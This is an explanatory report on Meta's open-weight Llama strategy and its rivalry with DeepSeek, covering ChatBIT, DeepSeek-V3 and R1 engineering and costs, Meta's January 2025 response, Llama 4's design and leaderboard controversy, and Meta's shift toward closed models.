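# Meta's response to DeepSeek and its argument that American open models must stay ahead of China's

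## Llama, China and DeepSeek's models before the January 2025 shock

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, developed a family of language models called Llama in 2023 and 2024 and released them for free. In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek, a small Chinese laboratory, released two free models, V3 and R1, which matched or beat Llama at a much lower reported training cost. Meta studied DeepSeek's methods and also concluded that if the whole world is going to build on one free model, the United States should want that model to be American. Meta moved from Llama to closed models in 2026, and when it resumed open releases, it again cited competition with China.

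Much of this reasoning, and the main objection to it, predates the DeepSeek episode. At that time, people in Washington worried that China would profit from Llama.

### Open weights, and why Meta gave them away

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Companies such as OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish them. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model in private, retrain it for a special purpose or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer may still keep the training data secret. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek disclosed theirs, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried in January 2025. Meta calls its releases "open source", but the Open Source Initiative,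 which maintains the usual definition of that term, rejected the label for Llama 2 in July 2023 because Meta restricts what people may do with the model, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. By late 2024 the third generation ran from version 3 to version 3.3, in sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic disciplines. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, came out in July 2024. Meta's researchers wrote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 and close to the best models of the day.

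Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so giving a model away loses it little revenue. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* traces the decision to early 2023, when ChatGPT had all the attention and Meta, after a decade of AI research, reportedly felt left behind. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, proposed an open release. The company's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries could use the model and that regulators would take notice. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, sided with LeCun. Openness helped with recruiting, since academics like to publish, and it brought in outside work. David Evan Harris, a former Meta research manager, told GZERO Media that it "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta". Zuckerberg also named Apple's limits on its platform as a major reason for wanting an open alternative in AI, and he said that Llama would have to stay open "generation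 after generation" to become the industry standard.

These motives have nothing to do with China, but by March 2024 Meta was also making a national case for open models. In a formal submission to the US government, it argued that the country would gain if developers everywhere built on American technology (Meta, 2024).

### The theft argument and Khosla's objection

In July 2024, Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, as supporters of closure hoped. He reasoned that China's spies are good, that a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to stop the theft. (The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, small enough for a large thumb drive.) A world of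 closed models would therefore leave the leading ones with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while universities, start-ups, small firms and America's allies went without. In his view, closing the models would deny China nothing and forfeit America's real advantage, which he took to be open and decentralised innovation.

Zuckerberg's argument for publishing models depends on how easily they can be stolen, which is partly up to the companies. Weak security is as much a reason to improve security as to publish. A stolen copy may arrive late and serve only one agency, while a public release is available to every laboratory and company in China on the first day. Meta formally blocked access to Llama from China, though anyone could get round the block through other sites, and Zuckerberg acknowledged in a 2024 interview that openness might benefit Chinese rivals. He thought openness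 was worth that risk because "locking everything down would hamstring us", as quoted by TechCentral.

Vinod Khosla thought the risks of releasing Llama openly outweighed the benefits. Khosla, a venture capitalist who had championed open-source software as a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was also an early investor in OpenAI, which sells access to closed models. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 he asked the investor Marc Andreessen, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" In May he called the release of Llama a "national security hazard". LeCun replied, according to Benzinga, that China's government fears losing control of AI more than liberal democracies do, and that only open platforms can give people a wide variety of AI assistants. His reply supports openness at home but does not address the question of military advantage.

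Khosla's position was narrower than his slogans. In *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact* (Albergotti, 2024), he said the United States should stop the open release of state-of-the-art models "but only state-of-the-art models". In an interview with Obvious Ventures, he praised OpenAI for delaying a release by a month or two so that security officials could vet it, and said Meta had not done the same. He had a financial stake in closed models, as Meta had in open ones. In March 2026 he was still describing a "techno-economic war" with China, according to *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* (Gordon, 2026). His objection to open release assumes that American open models are well ahead of what Chinese laboratories can build themselves.

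### ChatBIT and the opening to the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2024, news reports gave the objection a concrete example. The fullest account, Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), is a reprint of a Reuters story of November 1. Six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on military dialogue. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, for gathering and processing intelligence and, later, for command decisions. Llama's terms prohibit use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

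*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found that engineers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, had also used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In simulation, reward scores rose by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO were trying Llama 2 in simulated battles, and others were studying Llama for police work in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang. Cheung called Llama's licence restrictions "paper tigers".

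He was plainly right about enforcement. The evidence that Llama helped the Chinese military much is far weaker. ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, itself a small Llama derivative, using automatic scores for translation and summarisation, and Reuters could not confirm what the system could do. Its military training set held only 100,000 dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Accounts also differ on the base model. Reuters identified it as Llama 2, Cheung mentions Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama, and Just Security, a law and policy forum, says it was Llama 1. Either way, the base model was more than a year old.

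Meta's reply made two points that are slightly in tension. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. A spokesperson added that a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States. The second point is stronger, and it weakens the assumption behind the theft argument that China needs to steal.

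Three days after the Reuters story, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use of Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defence and security agencies and their contractors could use the model. He named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to pull together aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI, a company Meta had invested in (Fortune, 2024), was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. According to NDTV, Meta extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Clegg did not mention ChatBIT, but warned that China was racing to build its own open models and that a global standard would emerge with or without the United States.

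RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, later listed the change among cases in which Western companies appeared to have set their ethical principles aside. A simpler defence of the change than Clegg's is that the ban was holding back only the side that Meta said it wanted to help. Chinese army researchers had ignored it, while American contractors had reason to obey it because Meta could sue them.

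Outside commentators mostly agreed that older Llama models were of little value to China, but they drew opposite conclusions. Just Security argued that limits on American open models would hand much of the world market to adversaries. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought the danger was Meta's commitment to keep publishing stronger models, which could let China "leap-frog to the state of the art overnight". As evidence that the existing Llama models were harmless, it pointed out that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2.5, already rivalled the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on most benchmarks. DeepSeek released V2.5's successor on 26 December 2024.

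### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computation

DeepSeek is an offshoot of a quantitative hedge fund. Kevin Xu, an investor interviewed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, attributed its engineering skill to the fund, which financed the laboratory, did not press it to sell anything, and had run its own data centre since about 2019. DeepSeek's engineers trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a less capable version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules.

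The largest saving came from a mixture-of-experts design. Most of a language model's parameters sit in blocks that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B, every token passes through all of these blocks in full. DeepSeek's engineers divided the blocks into many small sub-networks called experts. A router picks the eight highest-scoring experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. V3 stores 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion, about 5.5 percent, for each token. This reduces the amount of arithmetic, but an operator still needs enough memory for all 671 billion parameters.

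In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may come to favour a few experts while the rest learn little and their chips sit idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty harms the model. DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company gave each expert a small bias that affects only the choice of experts, lowering it after any training step in which the expert had too much work and raising it when the expert had too little. Meta had considered mixture-of-experts for Llama 3 but chose a dense model "to maximize training stability". DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable failures during V3's training. One smooth run does not prove that Meta was wrong to be cautious, but it suggested that Meta's caution had a serious downside. Meta adopted mixture-of-experts for Llama 4.

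DeepSeek also reduced the memory its model needs while answering. To produce each new token, a model uses stored vectors, known as keys and values, for every earlier token in the conversation. DeepSeek compresses these into one short vector per token in each layer, from which the model can recover what it needs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that this takes 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest either model accepts, the total is about 9 gigabytes instead of 66.

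The engineers also did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range of values, so one very large number can reduce the precision of all the others scaled with it. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the network, and kept sensitive parts such as attention at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

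### The training bill

A common rule of thumb puts the computation needed to train a model at six operations per active parameter per token: two to run the model forward and about four to work out the corrections. Applied to the two technical reports, it gives:

- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

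The Llama figure agrees with the one Meta published. Training Llama took about eleven times as much computation as training V3. The two models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, so almost all of the difference comes from Llama's larger number of active parameters. Zhao and colleagues' more detailed count, which includes attention, gives 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, a ratio of about ten.

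DeepSeek's V3 had higher reported scores than Meta's Llama on two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, DeepSeek reported 75.9 for V3, while Meta had reported 73.3 for Llama. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 59.1 and 51.1. Each company ran its own tests, so small gaps mean little. V3 also came out five months after the Llama model, in a field where methods improve quickly.

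The famous $5.576 million figure is the number of chip-hours used in training multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the 2,048 chips, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, a little under two months. Teaching the model to handle long texts added 119,000 chip-hours and the final tuning 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

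DeepSeek's engineers wrote that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, failed runs and the purchase of chips, and the rent is notional if, as Xu said, DeepSeek ran its own data centre. The figure is roughly what it would cost to repeat one successful run on rented machines once the method is known. The proper comparison is with a single Llama run. For that comparison, operation counts are better evidence than dollars, because outsiders can check them against the published design and the reported number of tokens.

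*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company built its reasoning model R1 from the base version of V3. Its researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples from people. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, coding or logic. A program gave credit for a correct result and for setting out the reasoning in the required format, and training favoured answers that scored above the average of their group. R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps, but its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1 the researchers therefore started with several thousand examples of readable reasoning, and later added a round of ordinary fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. They published R1's weights on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and by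 Xu's account people in the West took about a week to grasp what the company had released.

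## January 2025: the war rooms and the public readings

Zuckerberg praised DeepSeek before R1 came out. Fortune's *Zuckerberg says companies need more masculine energy* (2025) reports that the podcaster Joe Rogan published a conversation of nearly three hours with him on 10 January 2025. The Japan Times reported that Zuckerberg called DeepSeek's system a "very advanced model" but had misgivings about the company's connections to China. R1 was ten days away, so he presumably meant V3, which LeCun had described as "excellent" in December. Meta's leaders therefore knew of DeepSeek and thought well of it at least two weeks before investors panicked.

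Some of Meta's staff seem to have taken it harder. After R1's release, an anonymous user wrote on Blind, a forum for verified employees of large technology companies, that V3 had already beaten Llama 4, Meta's unreleased next model, on benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek puts pressure on Meta with open source AI models*, the user also described engineers working frantically to analyse DeepSeek's methods and copy what they could. The user claimed that Meta's AI division, which was meant to be small and technical, had swollen as employees rushed to join it, and that one department head earned more than DeepSeek had spent on training. The pay comparison relies on the $5.576 million figure, so it understates what DeepSeek spent.

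On 24 January Zuckerberg announced on Facebook that Meta would spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres, and LeCun posted his interpretation of DeepSeek's success. The Decoder took the timing as a sign that the two had agreed to answer the rumours indirectly. But Zuckerberg had other reasons to speak. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, days earlier, and Meta was about to report quarterly results.

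### The war rooms

On 26 January The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had formed four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek. *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) gives the fullest account. Two of the teams were to work out how DeepSeek had lowered the cost of training and running its models, so that Meta could do the same with Llama. A third was to find out what data DeepSeek had trained on, and the fourth was to consider how Meta might restructure Llama to be more like DeepSeek's models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform even the next version of Llama.

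A Meta spokesman, identified in The Decoder's *Chinese AI startup Deepseek rattles US tech sector* as Jon Carvill, replied that the company regularly evaluates all competing models and had done so since it formed its generative AI group. He did not deny in that statement that the four teams existed, and a company that routinely evaluates its rivals can still form emergency teams when one of them surprises it.

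The Information relied on two unnamed employees with direct knowledge of Meta's efforts, and on only one of them for what the two cost teams were doing. Outsiders cannot verify the Blind post, and its author may have been one of The Information's two sources, so the two accounts may not be independent. The best corroboration came from Zuckerberg, who told investors on 29 January that Meta was "still digesting" DeepSeek's novel methods and hoped to adopt some of them. His remarks confirm that Meta was studying those methods, but not how many teams were involved or how alarmed they were.

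The claim that V3 had beaten Llama 4 is harder to judge. Zuckerberg said on the same call that Llama 4 was "making great progress in training", but the only version he said had finished pre-training, the long first stage of learning from text, was the small Llama 4 mini. Any comparison the Blind author had seen probably involved an unfinished model. Later that year, Huang's *Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups*, again citing two unnamed people, reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because it fell short of the company's hopes on benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Their account is consistent with Oldham's reported worry, but it doesn't show that V3 was ahead in January.

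A Meta employee told the Financial Times that the main frustration was "Why didn't we come up with this first?", according to Futurism's *Pants Down*. Part of the answer is that DeepSeek had tested the two main elements of V3's design in its predecessor, V2, while Meta had taken a cautious approach with Llama 3.

### Vindication, or a lost lead

On Monday 27 January, American and European technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in value. Meta's shares rose 1.9 percent. Bloomberg, in a report carried by TechCentral, tentatively attributed the rise to Zuckerberg's willingness to spend. Cheap, capable AI also threatened Meta less than it threatened most of the companies that fell, because Meta buys chips and gives its models away instead of selling chips or charging for access to a model.

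Two days later Cade Metz and Mike Isaac reported in the New York Times that people at Meta saw DeepSeek's breakthrough as proof that the company had been right to give its technology away in 2023. According to TipRanks' summary of the story, *Meta gave away its AI technology which DeepSeek used, NY Times says*, DeepSeek had used Meta's technology along with other free tools, and Meta's executives concluded that upstarts now had a chance against the giants. This view is compatible with the panic on Blind, because the executives were defending a strategy that could be sound even if the model the worried engineers had to deliver was behind.

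Even Meta's strategy looked weaker after January than its executives admitted. One of the people Bloomberg interviewed said that Meta had given Llama away partly for "a chance to own the ecosystem", which DeepSeek now put in doubt. Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025) pointed out that Meta had spent two years presenting itself as the opposite of OpenAI, but that DeepSeek had emerged as "the real open-source disrupter". January was a good month for Meta if its aim was for free models to do well, but a bad one if it wanted developers everywhere to build on Llama.

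### LeCun's reading

LeCun addressed his post of 24 January to people who looked at DeepSeek and concluded that China was surpassing the United States in AI. He told them they were "reading this wrong" and that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." He said DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open-source software, such as PyTorch, a programming library for building neural networks, and Llama, both from Meta. DeepSeek's researchers had added new ideas, and because they published the results, everyone else could benefit too. Kellogg transcribed the full post in *what’s this?* and added an objection. He suspected that China's leaders probably do see a contest between China and the United States, whatever researchers think.

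LeCun was making two factual claims, and DeepSeek's own papers allow a test of both.

The evidence does not quite show that open models were surpassing closed ones. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, on ten benchmarks, and each model leads on five. R1 scored 79.8 percent against o1's 79.2 on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, and 97.3 against 96.4 on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. It trailed on GPQA, with 71.5 against 75.7, and on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, with 30.1 against 47.0. R1's leads are all 2.5 points or less, while o1 leads by almost 17 on SimpleQA. The o1 figures are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble using o1 from mainland China, so small differences may come from how each company ran its tests.

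Another weakness of AIME 2024 as evidence is that its questions, or discussions of them, might have been in the training data despite DeepSeek's efforts to filter them out. On the 2025 competition, held after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent. Human judges also rated the two models similarly on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On the day of LeCun's post, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in a ranking adjusted for style differences such as length and formatting.

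R1 had matched OpenAI's o1 a few months after o1's first release. That was a remarkable result for a free model, but "surpassing" overstated it. A sceptical column in Fortune (2025) argued that R1 was no smarter than earlier models, only cheaper to train.

Both readings could also be true at once, although LeCun presented them as alternatives. R1 was both open and Chinese, and nobody could tell from one model whether its openness or its origin mattered more. A comparable American open model would have supported his reading much better, but Llama was the obvious candidate, and Meta had not yet released any model like o1.

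### What DeepSeek owed to Meta

DeepSeek did use PyTorch, but that does little to support LeCun's argument, because most AI laboratories use it, including those that sell closed models. DeepSeek also drew on Llama, but less over time.

DeepSeek's first general language model, described in January 2024, largely followed Llama's layer design. V3 departs from that design only where doing so saves the most memory and computation. Llama's designers save memory by letting several attention heads share one set of stored keys and values, while DeepSeek's engineers compress the keys and values into a smaller vector. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on how fast language models can generate text, explains that engineers can merge much of the work of unpacking this vector into calculations the model has to make anyway. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* traces both the compression and the mixture-of-experts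 design to DeepSeek's earlier work.

V3 does draw on Meta's published research. During training, it learned to predict the next token and tokens further ahead, which improved its scores and can also speed up its answers. DeepSeek's researchers credit the technique to a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta. The technique is a better example of LeCun's point about open research than Llama is.

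R1 did more to improve Llama than Llama did to improve R1. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples and then trained six smaller models on them, a process known as distillation. Two of the six were versions of Llama. The larger, with 70 billion parameters, solved 70.0 percent of the AIME 2024 problems after this training, compared with 9.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama's weights gave DeepSeek a convenient base for a smaller reasoning model, and Llama users got a free version that could reason, which is the exchange LeCun described. But the other four models were versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and one less than half the size of the larger Llama scored 72.6 percent on the same test, so by January 2025 DeepSeek could have done without Llama.

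LeCun's post about open research building on open research also left out a possible contribution from closed models. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not add such answers on purpose.

### Why Meta kept spending

After chip stocks fell, LeCun wrote that the market's reaction was "woefully unjustified", according to Capacity's *Meta’s AI chief*. He thought investors had misunderstood what the big companies were buying. Much of the money was going into inference, the work of running a finished model for its users, and only part into training. He expected inference to become more expensive as companies added video understanding, reasoning and large memories to their assistants. He thought the only real question was whether users would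 pay enough, "directly or not", to justify the cost.

Zuckerberg made much the same case on the earnings call of 29 January, transcribed in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025). A JPMorgan analyst asked him what cheaper training meant for the investment Meta would need. He answered that Meta and other laboratories had already expected pre-training to take a smaller share of their computation, but that this did not mean they would need less in total, because a reasoning model gives better answers when it does more computation on each question. Training costs the same however many people use the model, whereas Meta, which serves billions of people, has to pay for every answer the model gives. He also thought the change favoured Meta, because its profits could pay for a quality of service that companies without a strong business could not sustain.

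Meta therefore kept its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, up from $39 billion in 2024 (Oreskovic, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg*). Zuckerberg said that Meta might "learn otherwise at some point", but that it was "way too early to call that".

Simple arithmetic supports his point about training. The Decoder put the chip time for Llama's 405-billion-parameter model at about eleven times V3's, or roughly 31 million chip-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $61 million, around a thousandth of Meta's planned spending for 2025. Experiments and larger models would add a great deal to that, but a cheaper final run could not by itself have changed the budget much. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said that most of the budget would go to Meta's core business, not generative AI, and that Meta could reassign chips bought for generative AI to the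 systems that choose posts and advertisements.

The argument from inference is weaker than either man made it sound, because DeepSeek's methods also make inference cheaper. Its model needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as the largest Llama, and OpenAI was charging 17 to 27 times as much as DeepSeek for comparable services. If each answer costs far less, Meta needs its huge data centres only if people ask for many more answers, or much longer ones. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was predicting such a rise in use, citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource often increases total demand for it.

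R1's results give some support to this idea. On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's entire answers averaged 711 tokens. R1 solved 61.8 percent of the problems and GPT-4o 24.7 percent. Twelve times as many tokens would more than cancel a tenfold saving on each one. But R1 wrote fewer than 100 tokens for the easiest questions. Li said that on WhatsApp, where people used Meta's assistant most, they mainly wanted information, help with learning and emotional support. It was far from obvious that such conversations needed long reasoning.

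No one on the call answered LeCun's question about who would pay. Li mentioned paid recommendations and a premium version of the assistant as possibilities, but said Meta was not focusing on either yet.

### An American standard

Zuckerberg made his most political remark while answering a question from Goldman Sachs about how open source might lower costs. He began with the example of Open Compute, Meta's project for sharing its data-centre equipment designs. Meta was not the first company to design its own equipment and would have gained little from secrecy, so it published the designs. Other companies adopted and improved them, suppliers standardised on them, and prices fell. He expected the same with Llama. If enough people used it, chip makers and software companies would adapt their products to it, and Meta would share in the savings.

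He then turned to DeepSeek, saying that there was going to be one open-source standard globally and that "for our kind of national advantage, it's important that it's an American standard." He added that the recent news had "only strengthened our conviction" that Meta was right to pursue this.

Zuckerberg and LeCun both thought DeepSeek's success showed the strength of open development, wanted Meta to learn from it, and believed that serving users would keep the data centres busy. Zuckerberg sounded like LeCun when he said that the field learns from every new company with an advance, "whether it's a Chinese competitor or not".

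LeCun and Zuckerberg disagreed about whether the nationality of the best open model matters. LeCun had told people not to see a contest between China and the United States. Five days later, Zuckerberg described such a contest to investors and included Llama in it. If LeCun was right, a better open model from DeepSeek was good news for Meta, which could study it and use what it learned. Zuckerberg agreed that Meta could benefit from DeepSeek's methods, but he did not want the world's developers to build on a Chinese model.

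If LeCun was right that open models were overtaking closed ones, Zuckerberg's worry was more pressing. More of the world would come to depend on the best open model, which in January 2025 was R1.

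## Meta's models after DeepSeek: Llama 4, a closed model and a return to open weights

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, eleven weeks after DeepSeek's R1. It was Meta's first family of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token. It was also the first release that could show what Meta's engineers had learned from DeepSeek.

### What Meta built

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a paper of technical notes on the family, Meta also described a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training.

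| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 15.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2 trillion | 288 billion | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |

Scout and Maverick need about the same amount of arithmetic per token, but Maverick divides its parameters among 128 experts, compared with Scout's 16, and takes almost four times as much memory. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Meta had used Behemoth to train both models.

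Meta said Maverick matched an updated version of DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. Meta's own figures roughly support this. Maverick scored 69.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 68.4 for V3. It trailed slightly on MMLU-Pro, with 80.5 against 81.2, and by at least two points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. This was a real gain in efficiency over V3, but R1 was the model that had alarmed Meta, and Meta had no reasoning model to compare with it. Willison found only a "coming soon" page for one.

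Meta also trained Behemoth with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek had trained V3. Its engineers reported 390 trillion operations per second on each of 32,000 chips. They had reached 380 to 430 trillion with 16-bit numbers when they trained Llama 3.1 405B, so the change brought no visible gain in speed. One likely reason is that chips running a mixture-of-experts model must keep sending tokens to one another and often wait. DeepSeek's engineers had worked hard to hide those delays.

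### Did Meta copy DeepSeek?

In July 2025 CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek's R1 had caught Meta off guard and led it to reconsider Llama's architecture. *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, quotes the story at length. According to CNBC's sources, some employees wanted Llama 4 to remain a dense model like Llama 3, and Meta had originally planned to build better voice recognition on that design. Executives chose a mixture-of-experts model partly because of what DeepSeek had done, and they hoped it would be cheaper and might put them ahead of OpenAI.

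DeepSeek built R1 on V3, then used R1's answers to train two versions of Llama. Siegler reverses this when he also says that DeepSeek had largely distilled R1 from Llama, which would mean Meta was copying its own work.

The dates make it unlikely that R1 started Meta's work on mixture-of-experts. When R1 appeared, Zuckerberg had already said that the next Llama could come out early in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and by 29 January a small version had finished pre-training. Behemoth allows a rough check. Meta said its training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. With the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, a full run at the reported speed would take:

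- Operations needed: 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25
- Operations per second: 32,000 × 390 trillion ≈ 1.25 × 10^19
- Time: about 4.2 million seconds, or 48 days

Llama 4 came out 75 days after R1. Developing it in response to R1 was not impossible, since Behemoth had not finished training, but it would have left Meta very little time to choose a design, test it, train the smaller models with Behemoth's help and tune them for release.

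DeepSeek could have influenced Meta earlier, though. It had published V2, which already had the main features of the design, in May 2024, and V3 on 26 December. Meta could also have drawn on Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model that the French company Mistral had released in December 2023.

Llama 4 also differs from V3 in ways a straightforward copy would not. In Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, each token goes to one chosen expert and one shared expert, while V3's router picks eight. Meta also kept Llama's older way of saving memory instead of adopting DeepSeek's compression of keys and values. Meta was probably already working on mixture-of-experts models, and DeepSeek's success probably helped supporters of that design win the argument with colleagues who preferred a dense model. This is consistent with the account of CNBC's sources, who credited DeepSeek only "in part".

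### The leaderboard dispute

Llama 4 was poorly received. Fortune (2025) called it a flop two months after its release, citing complaints about a rushed launch, too little transparency, possibly inflated scores and signs that Meta was falling behind DeepSeek. CNBC's sources said that some developers had wanted a better version of Llama 3, which was a dense model, since dense models are generally easier to fine-tune and build into an app. Scout's main feature was accepting up to 10 million tokens at once, but *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that, according to Meta, even 1.4 million required eight H100 chips. Early users also complained about Scout's work on long texts.

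The worst damage came from LMArena, the new name for Chatbot Arena, where Maverick ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported the ranking and then corrected himself, because the second-place model was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement said that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but this was easy to miss. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. When they tested the downloadable Maverick, it ranked around thirty-second.

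Companies often tune a model for conversation, and Meta had disclosed that the model it entered on the leaderboard differed from the one it released. But a leaderboard is useful only if readers can get the models it ranks, and a company that gives its models away has even less excuse for entering one that nobody can download.

Critics made the more serious allegation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to benchmark questions. *Life After Llama* mentions this allegation as background to Meta's later reorganisation. Meta's head of generative AI denied it at the time, and no public evidence has proved it. In January 2026, after leaving the company, LeCun told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results. He was describing selective testing, which is misleading but different from training on the answers.

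Meta never released Behemoth. It had planned to do so in April 2025, then postponed the release to June and later to the autumn or beyond, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. People inside the company doubted that the model was good enough.

### From Llama to a closed model

Zuckerberg responded by creating a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which he announced to employees in a memo that Fortune (2025) published in full. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data. Scale AI's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer and took charge of the new unit. Meta also offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

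Quartz noted that Zuckerberg's memo did not mention open source, which he had called the path forward less than a year earlier. It also cited a New York Times report that Meta's executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama and perhaps using closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. CNBC's sources said that executives and some of the expensive new recruits were considering whether to abandon Behemoth and develop a stronger proprietary model.

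On 30 July Zuckerberg published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He still wanted to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but he said superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Six months earlier he had told investors that DeepSeek had only strengthened Meta's conviction about open source.

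Safety may have been a sincere reason, but it seems unlikely to have been the main one in July 2025. Llama 4 trailed Chinese models that anyone could already download, so publishing a successor of similar strength would have given attackers little. Meta's commercial reasons were more immediate. Siegler points out that Llama was expensive to maintain, that rivals could use it without contributing anything back, and that Zuckerberg had asked other companies to share the cost and none had agreed. DeepSeek had shown how much a competitor could gain from open research. LeCun thought that was the point of open research, but it also gave Meta a reason to keep its models private when it was about to spend far more on them.

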